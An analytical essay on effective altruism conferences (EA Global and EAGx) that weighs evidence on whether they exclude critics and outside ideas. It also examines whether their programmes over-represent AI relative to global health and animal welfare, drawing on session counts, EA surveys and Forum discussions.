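Organisers also have little to gain, on their usual measures, from inviting an opponent. A critic who leaves after an hour's debate adds almost no new connections, while a friendly meet-up can add dozens. In 2025 the Australasian team replaced its public Friday keynote with an organisations fair and networking time. Few members of the public had been coming, and the change worked well for attendees, but it also removed an easy way for outsiders to hear a talk and challenge it.

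Attendees' views are mixed. At Berkeley, they rated the conference 4.1 out of 5 for openness to ideas different from their own, but only 3.8 for expressing beliefs with humility. About a third of attendees answered the survey, and one of them wanted the sessions to do more to highlight disagreements within the movement. *Crowdsourced Criticisms* reports a harsher view from EA Global in San Francisco in 2022, where one attendee complained that conversation was boring because everyone believed much the same things. The interviewer spoke to only 13 people and looked for unhappy outsiders without much success, but could not interview people CEA had rejected because they were not there.

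The clearest allegation that organisers kept a subject off the programme also concerns EA Global. In *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events* (2026), the owner of a landscaping firm in Toronto asked why the San Francisco conference had paid so little attention to creeping authoritarianism. The author felt self-conscious about mentioning their anti-fascist activism, even in a workshop about widening the range of acceptable opinion. When they brought up the subject of people staying silent, another attendee booked a meeting to thank them. The author suspected that many people shared the concern, each assuming that nobody else did.

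One person replied that CEA had banned talks and events about democracy at the conference, citing its status as a tax-exempt charity. US law bars such charities from election campaigns but lets them discuss policy, so the commenter thought the real reason was fear of angering the Trump administration. They had helped run an unofficial event on democracy alongside the conference, and said it was well attended. They had also spoken to someone at CEA who was not directly involved in the policy but thought it came more from haste than from strategy. If this account is right, CEA's caution kept the topic out of the conference despite interest among attendees. Other Forum users openly disagreed about the post itself, including whether anti-fascist activists also threatened democracy.

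Organisers can invite outsiders more easily than critics. Amsterdam's speakers included the head of Helen Keller Intl, a large health charity, and Susi Snyder of ICAN, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its campaign against nuclear weapons. They brought experience from outside the movement but did not necessarily come to argue with it. The head of Helen Keller Intl was at her first EAGx, but GiveWell, an evaluator popular in the movement, already recommends her charity.

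Young (2022) asked Forum users for ideas in *What specific changes should we as a community make*, and one of the most popular was that EA conferences should invite critics and people from outside EA to speak. A member of CEA's events team broadly agreed. He said that one recent EAGx team had invited a vocal critic, who declined, and that CEA often approached outsiders whose work was relevant to EA Global. One declined invitation is weak evidence of openness. The organisers' write-ups from Berkeley, Amsterdam and Abuja describe no session by an opponent of effective altruism, though they don't list every talk.

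The claim that the conferences are closed to outside ideas is therefore more plausible than the claim that they are closed to outsiders, but nobody has measured it well. Hostile audiences are probably not the main obstacle. Thorstad, an academic critic of effective altruism, has sometimes faced pushback and felt frightened, but he finds the movement more open to criticism than many other communities he belongs to. An EAGx team could test the claim by giving a critic a main-stage slot and asking attendees afterwards whether they had heard a good argument against something they believed.

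## Do the programmes neglect other causes and push newcomers toward AI?

In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum counted the topics at that year's EA Global and EAGx conferences and found roughly three on AI or longtermism for every one on anything else. Someone else listed sessions from the EA Global London agenda and counted 12 that were longtermist and 9 that were not, a ratio of 4 to 3. That count left out office hours and topics that fitted neither group, such as founding startups.

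The ratio depends heavily on how one sorts the sessions. The list's author wasn't sure that biosecurity and nuclear war belonged under longtermism, and counting the three sessions on biosecurity and weapons of mass destruction as non-longtermist turns 12 to 9 into 9 to 12. Comparing the original 12 with only the sessions on global development and animals gives 12 to 5. Only four of the 21 titles were plainly about AI. Neither count is strong evidence about EAGx, because London was also an EA Global, not an EAGx, and the first commenter gave no list for the EAGx events.

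### How one programme became lopsided

The clearest figures for an EAGx come from Cambridge in 2023, where the organisers sorted their talks and workshops by topic. They counted 15 sessions on effective altruism itself, 9 on AI, 6 on other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and 4 each on animals, global health and biosecurity.

A Forum user who works on global health called it "a bit heartbreaking" to see so little on the subject in the programme, and guessed that more than a sixteenth of attendees leaned toward it. Global health's share of the sessions was in fact closer to a tenth than a sixteenth, but still less than half of AI's share, although the team's planning document had put both causes in the same top tier.

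The organiser in charge of content replied that the team had failed to meet its ambitions for a range of causes. Halfway through planning, the organiser had asked a colleague from the AI safety field to concentrate on AI sessions, while they divided their own time between the other causes and the rest of the conference. The programme still looked thin not long before the event, so the team sent many invitations from its existing lists, which by then were full of AI people.

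AI speakers were no more interested in coming than people from global health or animal welfare. Of the 23 AI speakers the team invited, 39% were interested, compared with 43% of the 14 from global health and 46% of the 13 from animal welfare. The rate was lower for biosecurity, at 33% of 15, and much higher for people working on EA itself, at 65% of 26. With numbers this small, the AI and global health rates are effectively the same, so more AI speakers than global health speakers were interested mostly because the team invited more of them. If it had also invited 23 people from global health, about ten would probably have been interested instead of six.

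The critic was encouraged that nobody had planned the imbalance. But another team could easily repeat it, since most EAGx organisers are short of time and few have a specialist for every cause. The Cambridge organiser advised others to start earlier and keep tracking the balance, and also thought an EAGx should show a wider range of causes than EA Global, because EAGx attendees have less experience.

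### Cambridge and Amsterdam compared

EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* (2025) gives a more recent programme. The table counts each Amsterdam session once, under the main cause in its description, and leaves out meet-ups and social events. A talk on using AI to forecast catastrophes counts as AI, and one on justice and longtermism counts as philosophy.

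| Subject | Cambridge 2023 | Amsterdam 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 6 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | 1 |
| Other existential risks, including nuclear war | 6 | 1 |
| Global health and development | 4 | 3 |
| Animals | 4 | 4 |
| Climate | not listed separately | 2 |
| EA itself, giving, skills and philosophy | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 31 |

AI accounted for about a third of the sessions devoted to a particular cause at both conferences, 9 of 27 at Cambridge and 6 of 17 in Amsterdam. Sessions on other catastrophic risks fell from ten to two. Together, sessions on AI and these other risks outnumbered those on global health and animals by 19 to 8 at Cambridge and by 8 to 7 in Amsterdam. Small differences mean little, because the two teams may have categorised sessions differently and Amsterdam published its line-up before the event.

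Global health also featured prominently in Amsterdam. It had only three sessions, but all of them were among the five headline sessions. AI had only one headline session, a talk by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on when to expect human-level AI.

A count by subject also doesn't show what speakers argued. Most people would classify the recorded EAGxCambridge talk by Thorstad, the academic critic, under existential risk, but he argues that believing existential risk to be very high can weaken the case for working to reduce it.

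Two programmes can't represent the whole series, and attendees usually see the full agenda only in the conference app. For 2026, the evidence is mainly organisers' promises. *EAGxOxford 2026* offered talks on AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, with sessions on how to choose between causes. Berkeley's organisers promised "a diverse range of cause areas" when announcing *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, but the conference's own page gave AI, biosecurity, global health, policy and movement-building as examples of relevant expertise and didn't mention animal welfare.

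### What a fair balance would look like

The programmes could be judged against what people in the movement think matters. Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* and found AI risks and global health tied for first. About 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare joined the leading causes for the first time. When respondents divided the movement's resources, they gave an average of about 37% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks) and 24% to near-term work for animals.

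If Amsterdam's 17 cause-specific sessions had matched the survey's shares, six would have been on catastrophic risks, six or seven on near-term human causes and four on animals. The actual numbers were eight, five (including climate) and four, so replacing two sessions would have been enough to match. Cambridge was much further off, with 19 sessions on catastrophic risks when the survey's shares would give nine or ten.

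About 600 people answered an earlier survey, in the winter of 2023–24, that covered AI separately from other risks. On average, they gave 23% of resources to AI, 30% to global health and 24% to farmed and wild animals combined. In Amsterdam, AI had 35% of the cause-specific sessions. Global health had 18%, less than its share in the survey, and animals had 24%, the same as theirs.

These averages combine groups with different priorities. According to Pedersen and Moss, highly engaged respondents gave 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 30% and 46%. A programme that matched the views of newer attendees would therefore include more global health than one for veterans. Application forms already ask about people's interests, so EAGx teams could publish a breakdown of the answers.

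However, a conference that only reflected what attendees already believed would give them little reason to reconsider. A cause's share of the budget is also a poor guide to the share of talks it should get, since a charity that needs millions for vitamin supplements may be able to explain why in an hour.

In a 2022 comment, Max Dalton, who then ran CEA, wrote that where CEA had to decide a content split, for example at EA Global, he wanted it to represent the range of expert views on which causes matter most. His best guess was that those views leaned toward longtermist or existential-risk work, "like maybe 70-80%", though he didn't think the data were very good. Cambridge's 19 out of 27 is 70%, at the bottom of that range. The weakness of Dalton's standard is that someone has to pick the experts, and many people who study the question professionally work for organisations that have already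 settled on an answer.

For an EAGx, the Cambridge organiser's standard seems better. They wanted attendees to see EA as a research question and not as a "pile of 'knowledge'" to absorb. Meeting that standard requires a solid case for each major cause, whatever its popularity, so that newcomers can compare them. The causes don't need equal numbers of sessions, and four good ones on global health might be plenty. The 2024 survey offers some support for this approach, since respondents tended to agree that they had learned a lot from people who prioritise different causes.

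### The case for more AI, and for less

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2025 that the movement should take on the job of making the transition to a society with human-level AI go well. He wanted some people to look at neglected questions beyond existing AI safety work, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and the governance of space, while others continued with global health, animals, AI safety and biosecurity. He suggested that perhaps 30% or more of the movement's curriculum should cover causes outside those four.

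His main reason was that AI was advancing much faster than most people had expected and hardly anyone was preparing for many of the consequences. AI safety already had fellowships and very well-paid jobs, but most of these other areas offered almost no way in. He agreed with the principles-first approach but worried that people could use it as cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had". He argued that a movement that follows its principles should change its priorities when the world changes.

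MacAskill's figure was for a curriculum, and he set none for conferences. Applied to an EAGx, his argument supports changing the AI sessions at least as much as adding more. Only one of the six AI sessions in Amsterdam, the talk on forecasting, came close to a topic on his list. He also admitted that these areas couldn't yet employ many people, so a newcomer inspired by one of them at a conference might have to work on something else for years.

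In a 2026 Forum discussion, one commenter argued for less emphasis on AI safety, saying that competition for jobs in the field was so fierce that another applicant added very little. They also thought there was better evidence that nuclear war or a pandemic could bring down civilisation than that AI could. And if disaster from AI is nearly certain, they argued, improving lives in the time left may do as much good as a hopeless attempt to prevent it. They concluded that AI safety is the top priority only for people who think disaster is neither too unlikely nor nearly certain. The commenter thought that range might be fairly wide, but not wide enough to justify abandoning every other cause.

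Crowding is a good reason not to add more talks on ordinary AI safety careers, and MacAskill would probably agree, since he expected most recruits to do more good in the neglected areas. It is a weaker objection to a session that helps newcomers understand how AI might affect their existing work. In global development, MacAskill's example, people could ask how to make sure the poor benefit from AI. Such a session could count as either AI or the other cause, which is another reason to be wary of ratios.

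### CEA's changing course

CEA's preferences show more directly at EA Global than in the EAGx programmes, and they have included causes other than AI. In a tenth-anniversary post about EA Global, CEA (2025) describes how its content organiser wanted more on animal welfare at the 2022 London conference and put together a panel on aquatic animals. One speaker, from the Shrimp Welfare Project, worried that if he didn't talk about shrimp, nobody would. A panel like this is worth one point in the 4-to-3 count, but after this one the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed the charity, which began to get much more attention.

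In 2024 CEA devoted its Bay Area EA Global to global catastrophic risks. The next year it returned to content from all causes, partly because of its principles-first approach. CEA also said that a large majority of the 2024 attendees would have come to a general conference anyway, which suggests that the theme brought in few extra people. The survey covered only attendees, so it couldn't measure how many people the theme had put off.

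Harling said CEA hoped the 2025 London conference would reflect both the roots of effective altruism and the ways it was changing. The speakers included the development economist Rachel Glennerster, and the programme had a panel on insect farming and a talk on early results from a model of digital consciousness.

CEA has also built up separate specialist events. CEA says it had an AI Events Program Lead by August 2025. It also runs the Summit on Existential Security, a much smaller meeting for leaders in that field, which grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024 and was held again in 2026. These events could leave the general conferences more room for other causes, or they could draw CEA's staff and attention toward AI.

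Some members think CEA already favours AI over other causes. In the 2026 discussion, one person wrote that the leaders of CEA and 80,000 Hours had mostly lost interest in views about causes that don't assume AI will soon transform the world. The same person acknowledged that CEA still invites people who work on global health and animals to EA Global and supports groups that discuss those causes, but said this was little compared with its support for AI. CEA's return to covering all causes in the Bay Area counts against the claim that its leaders have lost interest in the others. It doesn't answer the complaint that AI gets far more support, because CEA can include every cause at an event and still put most of its effort into one.

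Another participant, who doesn't work on AI, said that EA Global increasingly meant discussing their work with people who "can rarely help (or worse, look down on it)". They also said funding for other causes had dried up. Someone pointed out in reply that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had added $175 million to the $100 million it was already giving GiveWell for 2026. The critic conceded that they had overstated the funding problem, but the reply did not address their complaint about the conversations.

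Losing such people would matter more for EAGx than for EA Global. The critic of CEA and 80,000 Hours argued that conferences covering many causes had always been most useful to people still choosing a field, and that specialists gained more from their own field's conferences. If that is right, EAGx newcomers interested in global health depend on specialists who have little to gain from coming, and each specialist who stops coming makes the event less useful to those newcomers.

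### Pressure on newcomers

An EAGx could steer people toward AI without anyone trying to persuade them. *EAGxOxford 2026* (2026), the organisers' announcement, says that many attendees use their one-to-one meetings to get feedback on their plans or find funders, mentors and future hires. Attendees choose whom to meet, but only from those who come. If most of those who can offer a newcomer a job or a grant work on AI, AI will look like the practical choice, even if all of them give honest advice.

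Conference apps also carry a jobs board, and the mix of jobs on it could have a similar effect. The wider market includes jobs outside AI. In the 2026 discussion, someone found that the job board of Probably Good, a careers organisation, had added 148 roles in four days, only 10 of them in the AI safety category. But 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI, and one commenter had stopped recommending it for general career advice. Amsterdam's programme had career sessions for AI policy, climate and animal advocacy, but none specifically for global health.

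Organisers' idea of success may add to the pressure. CEA's analyst scored career changes the same way for all EA causes, but gave points to people who switched and none to those who thought hard and did not. Of six success stories CEA published from EAGx events in 2024, two were about AI and none was about global health or animals. Both AI stories came from the Austin conference, where a group of AI safety organisers met and another attendee heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project.

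At EAGxCambridge, 30% of survey respondents resolved to work full-time for an EA organisation or in one of the main causes, and 14.5% resolved to found an organisation. Far fewer than 14.5% will probably found one, so the 30% figure may also overstate how many will follow through. Neither figure shows which causes people chose or whether they felt pushed toward them.

The most concrete example of official promotion is an email from 2022. According to the commenter who counted 3 to 1, every EAGx attendee received a request to pre-order MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, because early orders would help the book reach more people. The person who disputed the count did not challenge this claim. The email promoted longtermism in general rather than AI careers, and it was easy to ignore, but it put the conference's name behind one side of an ongoing disagreement.

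First-hand accounts of pressure at an EAGx are hard to find. The complaint about being looked down on came from an experienced member and concerned EA Global. A former student's admission that they had made two career choices partly to gain credibility in the movement also concerned EA Global, and they didn't say that either choice involved AI. People who felt pushed and left have little reason to write about it on the Forum, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that newcomers aren't pressured.

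Accounts of being welcomed are easier to find, though the most detailed one is also about EA Global. Someone with 17 years' experience in technical and event management went to the London conference after six months in the community.

They had 12 one-to-one meetings, ruled out some career ideas, grew keener on others, and met a hiring manager who approached them about a job. They found most people "very kind and welcoming". But they had already taken four courses with BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, and arrived hoping to work in that field, so the conference helped them along a path they had chosen themselves.

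Pedersen and Moss found that engagement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities, with highly engaged respondents rating AI higher and global health lower. A single survey can't show whether the highly engaged heard good arguments, felt pressure to conform, or stayed while those who disagreed left, so the data can't settle the question.

Fodor and Tidmarsh's Australian study comes closer, because it followed the same people over time. Attendees' views on causes didn't shift significantly compared with those of people who hadn't gone. But the study was small, so it could have missed a modest push toward AI, and it could also have missed a short-lived one. Its attendees also already had so many friends in the movement that few can have been complete newcomers.
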